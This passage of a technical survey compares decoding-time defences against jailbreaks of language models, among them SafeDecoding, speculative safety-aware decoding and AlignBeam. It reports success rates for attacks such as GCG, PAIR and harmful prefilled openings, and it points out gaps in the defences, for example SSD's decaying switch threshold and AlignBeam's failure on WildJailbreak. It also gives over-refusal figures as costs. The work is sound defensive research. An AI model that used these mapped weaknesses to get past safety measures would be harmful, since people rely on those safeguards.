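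Extrapolating beyond the expert's probabilities helps when a jailbreak partly works on the expert too. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.60 and 0.30. The expert alone would comply, but SafeDecoding's scores are 0.20 for "Sure" and 0.70 for "Sorry", so the combined system refuses. SecDecoding uses the same effect, with a large multiplier. SafeDecoding is safer with rare tokens because a score can never exceed three times the expert's probability, so a token like "NetMessage" stays near zero however large the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

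### Why two tokens can be enough

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the start of a response. The KL divergence between a safety-trained model and the same model before safety training is large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and it helps explain why intervening on only two tokens can be effective.

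Gu and colleagues offer several reasons why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. People usually refuse at the start of a reply, so refusals in the training examples appear there too. Common training methods also penalise a model for moving far from its original distribution, which favours changing a handful of tokens over changing all of them. And a few changed tokens at the start are enough to turn the whole response into a refusal.

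Refusals vary little in how they begin. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 2's 7B chat model 50 harmful queries, every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". A similar count for newer models found that all refusals from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". Helpful answers can also begin with "I", which may be why SafeDecoding needs to correct a second token. Xu and colleagues found that correcting more than two tokens brought little further benefit.

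Shallow alignment also limits SafeDecoding, which gives almost no protection once a response has a harmful opening. Wang and colleagues set out to fix this failure.

### The original tests

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2's 7B chat model, both released in 2023, using six existing jailbreaks. None of these attacks was designed to get around SafeDecoding. The Vicuna results are below, with attack success measured by phrase matching and harm rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5.

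| Attack | How it works | Success, no defence | Success, SafeDecoding | Harm, no defence | Harm, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a nonsense string found by gradient search | 100% | 4% | 4.70 | 1.12 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 88% | 0% | 4.92 | 1.08 |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 88% | 4% | 4.66 | 1.22 |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in a fictional scene | 100% | 0% | 3.62 | 1.08 |
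| SAP30 | Uses partly machine-written attack prompts | 83% | 9% | 4.18 | 1.34 |
| GPTFuzzer templates | Reuses jailbreak templates from the internet | 40% | 5% | 3.63 | 1.44 |

Both measures fall, so the improvement doesn't come only from the model apologizing more often. Llama 2 resisted most of these attacks even without SafeDecoding, which lowered the two highest success rates from 32% to 0% (GCG) and from 18% to 4% (PAIR).

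The expert alone was nearly as safe as SafeDecoding. The four attacks that Xu and colleagues compared had success rates between 0% and 18% against it, and its harm scores were about the same as SafeDecoding's. But it had also learned to refuse harmless requests, and its MT-Bench score was 3.46, compared with 6.70 for Vicuna and 6.63 for SafeDecoding. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.07. Letting the base model take over after two tokens probably gives it a chance to recover from an overcautious start.

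Correcting only the first few tokens also keeps the added time low. Generation took 7% more time per token on Vicuna and 3% more on Llama 2. Two extra passes through a model of the same size add about 4% to the time for a 50-token response, so these figures are roughly as expected.

Models with weaker safety training were harder to protect. On Guanaco, another open chat model, GCG still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 98%. Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, refused only when Xu and colleagues instructed it to reject every request. With SafeDecoding, it still complied with 66% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, down from 90%, and DeepInception still succeeded every time. Steering the first tokens toward a refusal does less when the base model doesn't tend to continue one.

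Xu and colleagues also report that in 31 of 250 responses (12%), the model refused at first and then complied. They call such cases rare, but 12% is higher than any of the attack success rates for SafeDecoding in the table, and phrase matching would count all of these responses as refusals. This problem may explain Guanaco's results under DeepInception, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 2% but the average harm score fell only from 4.34 to 2.54.

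### What other groups measured

Several later papers independently reran SafeDecoding as a baseline. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, largely confirmed the results for Vicuna, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. SafeDecoding cut GCG's success rate from 90% to 2% and DeepInception's from 64% to 0%, but AutoDAN succeeded 10% of the time, more often than in the original tests. Translating the requests into other languages worked 12% of the time, down from 30% without the defence. Phrase matching gave a rate of 40% instead of 12%, possibly because it missed refusals in those languages.

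Gu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding barely affected ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with SafeDecoding and 100% without it. On Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SafeDecoding often ended the response before any text appeared, so they gave no score.

Results for the same model can also differ widely between groups. On Qwen2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues measured a fall from 78% to 50% for PAIR, while *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 70% to 14%. The groups may have used different attack prompts and different experts, since each base model needs its own expert.

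SafeDecoding's effectiveness can depend heavily on the expert's training data. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, ran SafeDecoding on Vicuna with the usual expert and with one trained on a different safety dataset. GCG attacks succeeded 0% of the time with the usual expert and 46% of the time with the other. This supports training the expert on the model's own refusals, although Xu and colleagues got good results from a single expert trained on refusals collected from several models.

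Later measurements of over-refusal are less favourable to SafeDecoding than the original ones. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. SafeDecoding raised the false refusal rate from 20.0% to 28.4% according to a language-model judge, and from 26.8% to 65.6% according to phrase matching. The difference between the two measures suggests that many answers started with an apology but then helped.

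Maths results vary more. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Wang and colleagues report that Vicuna's score fell from 24.6% to 15.5%. These percentages measure how many words an answer shares with the reference solution, not how many problems Vicuna got right. Shen and colleagues counted correct answers and found a similar pattern, with Vicuna falling from 21.5% to 10.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 81.5% to 68.7%. But Fang and colleagues found almost no change on Llama 3 8B, from 72.3% to 72.2%.

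One possible explanation is that Shen and colleagues describe SafeDecoding as correcting every token. If they ran it that way, their figures overstate how much the original method slows generation. This wouldn't explain the Vicuna result from Wang and colleagues, who describe correcting only the first few tokens and measured a slowdown of 2% to 7%, which is consistent with that description.

General helpfulness also fell by more than Xu and colleagues had found. Fang and colleagues measured a drop from 6.56 to 5.80 on MT-Bench for Llama 3 8B. On Just-Eval, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 5, Llama 2's average fell from 4.11 to 3.56 in Gu and colleagues' tests, compared with 4.45 to 4.32 in Xu and colleagues'. SafeDecoding does stop many familiar jailbreaks on Vicuna and Llama 2, but it also reduces helpfulness, contrary to the original claim.

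### Switching to the expert when the models disagree

Fang and colleagues' SafeThinker adjusts its level of protection to each request. A small classifier attached to the base model estimates whether the request is harmful. For requests classified as harmful with high confidence, the system returns a fixed refusal. For those classified as safe with high confidence, a safety-tuned copy of the base model writes the whole answer. The system combines the two models only when the classification is uncertain, as it is for most jailbreaks.

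That combination starts like SafeDecoding, by widening both lists until they share k tokens. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two distributions over the shared tokens, which is 1 when the proportions are the same and 0 when there is no overlap. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system takes the twin's most likely token and ignores the base model; otherwise, it uses an ordinary mixture.

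In the four-token example, the cosine is about 0.25, so the response opens with "Sorry" at any threshold above that. An equal mixture would have opened with "Sure", so the switch removes the mixture's main weakness. It also avoids negative scores, because the system never has to extrapolate beyond the expert.

On Llama 3 8B, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak to below 1%. SafeThinker did only slightly better against them, but it scored higher on MT-Bench (6.39 versus 5.80). On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeThinker cut PAIR's success rate to 0%, compared with 14% under SafeDecoding, but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench (6.92 versus 7.01).

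Fang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the combination rule, DeepInception succeeded 21.9% of the time on Llama 3, almost as often as with no defence. When every request went through the rule, no jailbreak succeeded more than 0.2% of the time, so the rule seems to account for most of the protection against jailbreaks. But the rule requires running both models at every token of an uncertain request, while SafeDecoding runs both for only the first two tokens.

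### A gate that adds up disagreement

Shen and colleagues also let the expert intervene only when the models disagree, but their system keeps a running total instead of judging each token separately. The "single neuron" in their title is a counter modelled on a biological nerve cell, and they add it to the decoding procedure rather than finding it inside the language model. At each token t, the system computes the disagreement

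I(t) = ½ · Σ |p(x) − p′(x)|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It then updates the counter:

v ← (1 − 1/τ) · v + I(t)

The constant τ determines how quickly old disagreement fades. When the counter v reaches a threshold, the expert influences that one token and the counter resets. Otherwise, decoding keeps the base model's top token.

The disagreement in the four-token example is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 opens the gate immediately. With a threshold of 1, the gate stays shut, "Sure" is generated, and any correction has to come later. A later correction can still work because the expert here, a model of about 1 billion parameters, was trained to recover from harmful openings.

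When the gate opens, the system uses SafeDecoding's rule with a smaller α. Before answering, the base model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting, and the system combines the ratings into one risk score. A score above 5 sets α to 0.9, and anything lower sets it to 0.1. At 0.1, the expert can change the base model's choice only if the base model's probabilities for its top two tokens are within about 0.11 of each other. A jailbreak that gets a low risk score therefore removes most of the protection, regardless of the counter.

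On Vicuna, the gate cut the success rate of GCG from 96% to 4%, PAIR from 76% to 6% and AutoDAN from 86% to 2%. SafeDecoding did slightly better on all three, at 0%, 4% and 0%, but the gate reduced accuracy less. With the gate, Vicuna solved 17.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 10.5% under SafeDecoding, and Llama 3.1 solved 78.8%, compared with 68.7%.

There is weaker evidence that a neuron-like counter is the right kind of gate. Shen and colleagues compared it with a moving average of the disagreement at the same thresholds. At a threshold of 1, GCG succeeded 4% of the time with the counter and 96% with the average, exactly the rate without any defence. The averaging gate probably never opened, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 almost never reaches 1, while the counter adds them up and can go well beyond it. At a threshold of 0.5, both gates stopped GCG completely, and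 PAIR succeeded 2% of the time with the counter and 14% with the average. The counter may still be better, but a fair test would use the best threshold for each gate.

Selective intervention doesn't save much computing either. The expert has to process every token for the system to know whether the models disagree.

### Fixing only the first token

Gu and colleagues relied even more on the opening of a response for safety, controlling only its first token and using no second model. Their method collects 72 refusals from the base model, much as SafeDecoding does, and counts their first tokens. For Llama 2, 87.5% were "I", 8.3% were "As" and 4.2% were "It". The method then draws the first token of every response at these frequencies, whatever the request, and the base model writes the rest.

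On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 98% to 0% for GCG, from 88% to 0% for AutoDAN and from 88% to 6% for PAIR. ReNeLLM, which SafeDecoding had barely affected, fell from 100% to 46%. Two people read 50 responses per model that phrase matching had counted as harmless and found none that turned harmful later. Qwen2.5-7B was harder to protect. PAIR still succeeded 34% of the time, and DeepInception and ReNeLLM each succeeded 38% of the time. Whether the response continues as a refusal after the forced "I" depends on how strongly the base model's own safety training favours one.

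The time per token rose by only 2%, and the average Just-Eval score for Llama 2 fell from 4.11 to 4.05. False refusals on XSTest rose by one or two points for three of the four models, but from 12.0% to 20.8% for Gemma 2. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. Coding performance fell more, because code shouldn't begin with "I". Even after Gu and colleagues removed the introductory sentence, Qwen2.5's success rate on a set of coding problems fell from 72.0% to 63.4%.

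Forcing more tokens made Llama 2 less useful with little or no gain in safety. Forcing the first two gave the same average harm score as forcing one, but lowered usefulness by 11% instead of 1.5%. Forcing four made the model about 3% safer and 23.5% less useful, because harmless questions then also get answers that begin "I cannot fulfill".

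## Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding: a small safe model that also speeds up generation

SafeDecoding offers little protection once a response has begun harmfully, and it slows generation slightly. Wang and colleagues (not the SecDecoding team) published Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) in 2025 to solve both problems with one small model. They trained the small model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. It also drafts the text, so the large model mostly checks tokens instead of generating them one by one.

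### Speculative sampling

A large model is slow mainly because the hardware has to read all its parameters from memory for each new token. Checking several tokens in one pass needs only one such read, so it takes about as long as generating a single token. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used this to speed up Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 4-billion-parameter draft model. Each round has four steps:

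1. The draft model writes a few tokens, four in their main tests.
2. The large model reads the draft in one pass and produces its own distribution B for every position.
3. From left to right, the system accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, B(x)/D(x)), where D is the draft model's distribution.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from B − D, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from B.

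The draft model took 1.8 milliseconds per token and Chinchilla took 14.1, so a round took about 21 milliseconds and produced between one and five tokens. The method saves time if a round produces more than about 1.5 tokens on average. Chen and colleagues measured 5.7 to 7.5 milliseconds per token, which is 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast as Chinchilla alone.

The replacement step ensures that the output follows the large model's distribution. In the four-token example, suppose the safety-tuned model writes the draft and the base model checks it. The safety-tuned model proposes "Sorry" 55% of the time, but the system accepts it only one time in eleven, so "Sorry" ends up with its base probability of 0.05. The system rejects 70% of all drafts and nearly always replaces them with "Sure", which brings "Sure" back to exactly 0.70.

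In ordinary speculative sampling, the draft model therefore doesn't affect the safety of the output, whether it is cautious or harmful. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and compared it with a normal one under greedy decoding. The outputs were byte-for-byte identical in all 4,006 comparisons.

The guarantee no longer holds if the check is looser. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that save time by accepting more drafted tokens. With a pair of Llama 3 models, the combined system kept on average 92% of the large model's advantage over the draft model in maths, but only 68% of its advantage in resisting jailbreaks. Most of the loss in jailbreak resistance came from drafted tokens accepted early in the response. SSD also lets the draft model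 influence the output, but its draft model is the safer of the two.

### Two ways of combining the models

In the example, the acceptance rate of 30% equals the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the minimums from the first section. Speculative sampling therefore measures how much the two models disagree without extra computation. This is useful for detecting risk because a low acceptance rate could be a sign of a jailbreak if the small model has learned to refuse where the large model complies.

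Wang and colleagues first tried simply putting the small model into SafeDecoding's formula and adding speculative sampling. No single value of the strength α worked, because a large one made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model much worse at maths and a small one left it open to attack. SSD therefore switches between two schemes that both use SafeDecoding's formula with the small model as the expert, but with different values of α.

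**Intersection** favours quality. It takes its candidates from SafeDecoding's search, with ten shared tokens instead of five. If none of the large model's first few choices is among the shared tokens, the system uses the large model's top ten. For the Llama 2 models, α is 0.3, so the small model has 30% of the weight.

**Union** favours safety. The candidates are the top ten tokens of each model, so a refusal token that the large model ranks very low can still be chosen. α is 0.8 for the Llama 2 models.

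In the four-token example, with the safety-tuned model as the small one, the intersection scheme gives "Sure" a probability of 0.51 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the union scheme gives "Sure" 0.18 and "Sorry" 0.45. With greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used in their tests, the combined system would comply under intersection and refuse under union.

The change of weight probably matters more here than the change of candidates, because the token with the highest weighted average will usually be on both kinds of candidate list. When the two models rank different tokens first, α = 0.3 gives the small model's token the higher average only if the small model's margin between the two tokens is more than 2.3 times the large model's margin the other way. At α = 0.8, the small model's margin only has to be more than a quarter of the large model's.

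### One switching decision

Every response starts under intersection. After each block of seven tokens, the system computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the combined rule accepted. A ratio below 0.6 selects union for the next block, so at least five of the seven tokens have to match for the system to stay with intersection. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has this comparison the wrong way round, but the main text and the diagram agree that a low ratio leads to union.)

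Here is an invented example for a jailbreak prompt. The small model drafts three tokens per round, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Round | Small model's draft | Added to the response | Drafted tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I cannot help" | "Sure" | 0 |
| 2 | ", but I" | ", here" | 1 |
| 3 | "is a problem" | "is a guide" | 2 |
| 4 | "that I cannot" | "to" | 0 |

The response so far is "Sure, here is a guide to", which is seven tokens counting the comma. Three of them match the draft, a ratio of 0.43, so the system switches to union, and the small model now has 80% of the weight. An ordinary safety-tuned model might well continue the guide at this point, which is why the small model needs training in recovering from a harmful opening.

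Under union, the system usually picks the small model's tokens, so the match ratio should rise and return the system to intersection after a block or two. By then the response may have turned into a refusal that the large model will continue. If it hasn't, the match ratio will probably fall again and trigger another switch to union.

The threshold also falls by 0.1 after every block that leaves the scheme unchanged, and a switch resets it to 0.6. Wang and colleagues lower it because the two models agree more as the response gets longer. But after six unchanged blocks, or 42 tokens, the threshold reaches zero, and the system can hardly switch to union. A response that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later could therefore get past the check, and none of the reported tests isolates this case.

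SSD drafts tokens in a way that resembles speculative sampling, but it checks each draft against a weighted combination of the two models' distributions. Its output therefore follows that combination rather than the large model's distribution. The combination also depends on how many earlier drafts matched.

### Tests with a harmful opening in place

Wang and colleagues used TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, as the small model for Llama 2 and Vicuna. In the main test, the attacker writes both the request and the start of the model's answer, which some services allow. The test set has 330 harmful instructions with answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and the attacker uses the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of each answer as the start. Another language model, Qwen-max, judged the results.

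The table shows attack success rates with 20 harmful tokens in place. For the "retrained" column, Wang and colleagues gave the large model itself the recovery training. The last row, from the paper's appendix, uses a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the small model.

| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
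| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | – | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | – | 1.5% | 5.9% |

SafeDecoding has almost no effect, as expected when the start of the answer is already fixed. SSD gets close to the retrained model on Llama 2 7B and does much better on Vicuna. Longer openings are somewhat harder to recover from. With 40 tokens, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 14.5% on Vicuna, but on Llama 3.1 the rate was 4.7%, slightly lower than with 20.

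SSD is weaker than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks. On Vicuna, SSD cut the success rate of GCG from 86% to 10%, PAIR from 80% to 18% and DeepInception from 58% to 8%, while SafeDecoding cut them to 0%, 4% and 0%. Wang and colleagues write that SSD matches or beats the strongest alternatives on Llama 2, but on the 7B model GCG succeeded 6% of the time against SSD and 0% against SafeDecoding, a difference of three responses across 50 prompts.

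The paper suggests that SSD does worse on Vicuna because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ in conversational style. Another possible reason is that SSD always gives the large model most of the weight for the first seven tokens, when a correction has the greatest effect. SafeDecoding, by contrast, corrects strongly from the first token.

An experiment on Llama 2 7B fits this second explanation. When Wang and colleagues raised the small model's weight under intersection from 0.3 to 0.6, GCG's success rate fell from 6% to 2% and PAIR's from 4% to 2%. These differences amount to only one or two responses. But attacks with a 20-token harmful opening became more successful, rising from 5.8% to 8.2%. A larger weight brings the combined distribution closer to the small model's, so more drafts match and the system switches to union less often. Strengthening the safe model in one scheme can therefore weaken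 the signal that activates the other. (The comparison of weights lists 4.5% for the default setting instead of 5.8%, but that figure and its harm score are identical to the retrained model's, so this looks like a copying error.)

Over-refusal hardly increased. On XSTest, Llama 2 7B's false refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 20.8% as measured by a language-model judge, and from 26.8% to 30.4% as measured by phrase matching. The retrained model's rates were 29.6% and 49.2%, respectively.

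### How much time drafting saves

With SSD, each token took 8% less time than without a defence on Vicuna, 11% less on Llama 2 7B and 29% less on Llama 2 13B (token-time ratios of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.71). The gain is larger for the 13B model because each avoided pass through it saves more time. Wang and colleagues measured this on only 50 prompts, ten from each of five datasets.

Like SecDecoding's claimed speedup, these ratios are relative to generating one token at a time, which is slower than what many operators already do. Zhang and colleagues note that Google uses speculative decoding for AI Overviews in Search and that the main serving programs support it. Wang and colleagues don't compare SSD with plain speculative sampling on the same models.

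*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the faster baseline, plain speculative decoding, which ran at 1.38 times normal speed on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.70 times on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. SSD's best ratio, 0.71, corresponds to 1.41 times normal speed. An operator who already uses speculative decoding might therefore gain no speed from SSD, and would probably lose some whenever the two models disagree.

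Xu, Zhang and colleagues also measured SecDecoding at 0.61 times normal speed on the Qwen3 model. They may have run it without the drafting that gave Wang and colleagues their speedup.

SafeSpec attaches a small safety classifier to the large model instead of mixing token distributions. The small model drafts whole steps of an answer, and the large model rates each step from 0 to 9. If a step looks unsafe, the system goes back, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and samples up to 20 alternatives. On the Qwen3 model, this cut the average success rate of seven jailbreaks from 65% to 7%, and generation ran at 2.06 times normal speed, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 1% to 10%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test SSD, so it's hard to say which approach would do better on the same models.

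Speed gains from drafting also depend on how busy the server is. Chen and colleagues processed one request at a time, which leaves a lot of arithmetic capacity free for checking drafts. A server that handles many requests at once has less free capacity. The gains depend on the text too, and *Mistletoe* (2026) describes inputs that make the large model reject most drafts.

### A weak model steering a strong one

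The main cost of SSD is in mathematics. These are scores on GSM8K, in percent:

| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | – | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | – | 10.3 | 75.2 |

These are called word-overlap scores, but they look more like shares of correct answers, since the 81.8% for Llama 3.1 8B almost equals the share that Shen and colleagues counted as correct. Perhaps they measure overlap only in the final answer.

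Llama 2 13B lost almost a fifth of its GSM8K score, while its ratings for helpfulness and clarity hardly changed. TinyLlama can write a clear sentence, but it does very badly at GSM8K, and even under intersection it has 30% of the weight at every token. If the large model gives several digits similar probabilities and TinyLlama strongly favors a wrong one, the combined distribution can favor the wrong digit too, and one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong.

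The match ratio can make this worse, because a low ratio can mean either that the small model is refusing a request or that it can't do the task. Wang and colleagues found clearly higher average ratios for GSM8K than for harmful requests, but a single hard problem could still push the ratio below the threshold and give TinyLlama 80% of the weight for the next seven tokens. These false alarms should become more common as large models improve and the gap in ability grows.

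Proxy tuning and SecDecoding are better protected against this problem because they use the difference between two small models. A mistake that both models make in the same way mostly cancels out, which leaves the effect of the extra training. SSD mixes in all of the small model's predictions, including those about arithmetic. But the second small model takes extra memory and time, and SecDecoding still depends on how well its small models understand the prompt. SecDecoding notes that they may miss a subtly disguised attack and then give too weak a signal.

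Retraining the large model lowered its maths score more than SSD did in all three cases that the table lets us compare. Retraining cut Llama 3.1's score from 81.8% to 10.3%, a drop so large that the training recipe may have suited that model badly. SSD's loss of 6.6 points on the same model is much easier to accept, although the model's helpfulness rating also fell, from 4.23 to 3.93 out of 5.

Wang and colleagues list the size of the models and the difference in style between TinyLlama and Vicuna as limitations. They lacked the hardware to test models above 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a 1-billion-parameter model can steer one fifty or a hundred times its size without a bigger loss of ability. SSD also requires both models to share a vocabulary, although they can come from different families. TinyLlama shares Llama 2's vocabulary, but the Llama 3 experiments needed a different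 small model with its own safety training.

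## AlignBeam: borrowing safety from a model with a different vocabulary

The two-model systems described so far need models that share a vocabulary, which rules out many useful pairs. A hospital might run a medical model built on Llama and want to use a small Qwen model to make it safer, but Qwen splits text into different tokens. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, June 2026) was designed for such pairs. Like SafeDecoding, it corrects only the start of a response, but it translates the second model's tokens through ordinary text.

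### Safety lost in fine-tuning

Companies often make specialist models by training a general chat model further on medical, legal or financial text. This can weaken refusals even when the new text is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions, models refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, a medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original. The gap was wider for the 32-billion-parameter version.

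The size of the loss varies a lot. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found that attack success on the safety-trained models rose by 3.3 points on average, but by 10.3 points for Gemma 2 2B after healthcare training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models had become less safe and one had become safer.

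Some of the damage shows up only under attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published specialist models built on Llama 2. All three refused all 100 plain requests sampled from AdvBench. But GCG attacks succeeded 31% to 66% of the time, and 8% to 29% of harmful requests from the models' own fields got through.

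### Why the probabilities don't line up

A tokeniser splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The same number can stand for "Sorry" in one model and for part of a chemical name in another, so adding the two models' probabilities for each number would be meaningless. Matching tokens by spelling helps, but some tokens exist in only one vocabulary.

After the combined system picks a token, a model with a different vocabulary may also have to continue from a fragment it rarely saw in training. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sofia", which one model builds up from "So" and another treats as a single token. When the system picks "So", the second model produces a garbled character. Such errors accumulate in long answers. Two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, but mixing them at every token lowered the score to 59.6%.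 Mixing them only where the token boundaries matched and the models didn't already agree raised the score to 77.6%.

The mixing method in that test, from Yao's *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (2025), combines only each model's most likely tokens. *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (2024) instead uses the union of all the vocabularies and re-encodes each chosen token for every model. Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025), require the models to agree on the spelled-out text. Mixing bytes instead of tokens, which a later section covers, avoids the vocabulary mismatch altogether. These methods are meant to make answers better rather than safer. Fragments are less of a problem for AlignBeam because it normally mixes only six tokens.

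### Translating the anchor's tokens

AlignBeam pairs the base model, usually a specialist, with an anchor, a small chat model that has had safety training. At each mixed position, it takes these steps:

1. Both models read the request and the response so far.
2. The system takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text and re-encodes the text with the base model's tokeniser.
3. If the text of an anchor token s becomes a single base-model token d, then d gets the score below.
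4. If the text splits into several tokens, the default version drops it.
5. The system rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1.

score(d) = α · S(s) + (1 − α) · B(d)

S is the anchor's distribution and B is the base model's. This is the mixture rule with weight α on the anchor, except that any token outside the anchor's top 50 gets zero probability, however high its probability under B.

This example reuses the four opening tokens, with the safety-tuned model as the anchor and α at the default of 0.5. "I" is one token in both vocabularies, so it maps directly and scores 0.5 · 0.35 + 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.25. If the base model has no token for "Sorry" and splits it into "S" and "orry", the default version drops it, even though the anchor gave it the highest probability. After rescaling, "Sure" has a probability of 0.54, "I" has 0.36 and "The" has 0.11.

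Another version keeps the first piece of a split token. "S" then scores about 0.30, but at the next step the anchor has to continue from a fragment, as with "So" and "Sofia".

For models from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens split into several pieces. AlignBeam drops these tokens by default, and the effect depends on which tokens split. On a finance model built on Llama 3, dropping them gave the same results as keeping their first pieces. On DeepSeek-Math, keeping the first piece raised refusals on AdvBench from 80.6% to 93.8%, so the default was probably discarding parts of refusals.

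### Three openings and a judge

With an equal mixture, "Sure" remains the most likely first token even if "Sorry" maps cleanly between the two vocabularies. AlignBeam therefore keeps the three most likely first tokens ("Sure", "Sorry" and "I") as separate openings. It extends each to N tokens, normally six, by always choosing the most likely token in the blended distribution. The base model then finishes all three responses alone.

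The small chat model used as the anchor also serves as the judge. It rates each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the one with the lowest rating, even if all three look harmful.

If an opening contains a stock refusal, the system also cuts the response off after about 20 more tokens, because models without chat training tend to ramble after refusing. The cutoff also leaves fewer tokens in which the model could comply after refusing.

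### Refusal rates

Chawla and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: a medical, a financial and a maths specialist, plus Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B without chat training. The anchor was always Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which shares a vocabulary only with the Qwen3 model. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models. The refusal columns come from phrase matching, and each benchmark's own judge model scored the other two.

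| Test | Refused, alone | Refused, AlignBeam | Judged safe, alone | Judged safe, AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1 | 91.5 | 66.5 | 97.2 |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 25.9 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 89.2 |
| HarmBench, requests with context | 19.0 | 72.3 | 55.1 | 85.5 |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.4 | 59.7 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 31.4 |

(The published average for the fourth column on WildJailbreak is 28.7, but it leaves out the maths model.)

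On 900 harmful medical requests, the share of the medical specialist's responses judged safe also rose from 77.3% to 96.8%.

AlignBeam clearly fails on WildJailbreak, a set of longer prompts that wrap a harmful request in several sentences of framing. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the short correction, since the harm can come after the sixth token. But they used a 20-token correction for DeepSeek-Math, because with six tokens it refused and then complied, and its refusal rate on WildJailbreak still rose by only 3.5 points. The anchor may itself comply with these prompts, in which case a longer correction wouldn't help.

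Results for models that already had safety training fit this explanation and show that adding a weaker anchor can make a safer model less safe. With AlignBeam, the judged score on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 81.4% to 62.9% for a wealth-management version of the same model.

The main tests also don't quite match the problem AlignBeam is meant to solve. On AdvBench and standard HarmBench together, the medical and financial models refused 34.5% and 28.1% of requests on their own, more than the 16.9% for Llama 3.1 8B without chat training. The maths model had never learned to refuse. These results therefore show that AlignBeam can add refusals to models that have few, but not that it can restore what fine-tuning removed. The wealth-management model is a better test of restoration, because fine-tuning had lowered its judged safety on Sorry-Bench from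 83.6% to 75.7%. AlignBeam raised it to 85.0%.

### Refusal phrases and judged harm

AlignBeam gained 53 points on AdvBench when scored by phrase matching, but only 31 when scored by the judge. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods score models without AlignBeam. A model without chat training often answers a harmful request with repetitive or incoherent text, which is harmless but contains no refusal phrase. Without AlignBeam, Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests by phrase matching, while the judge rated 52.5% of its responses safe.

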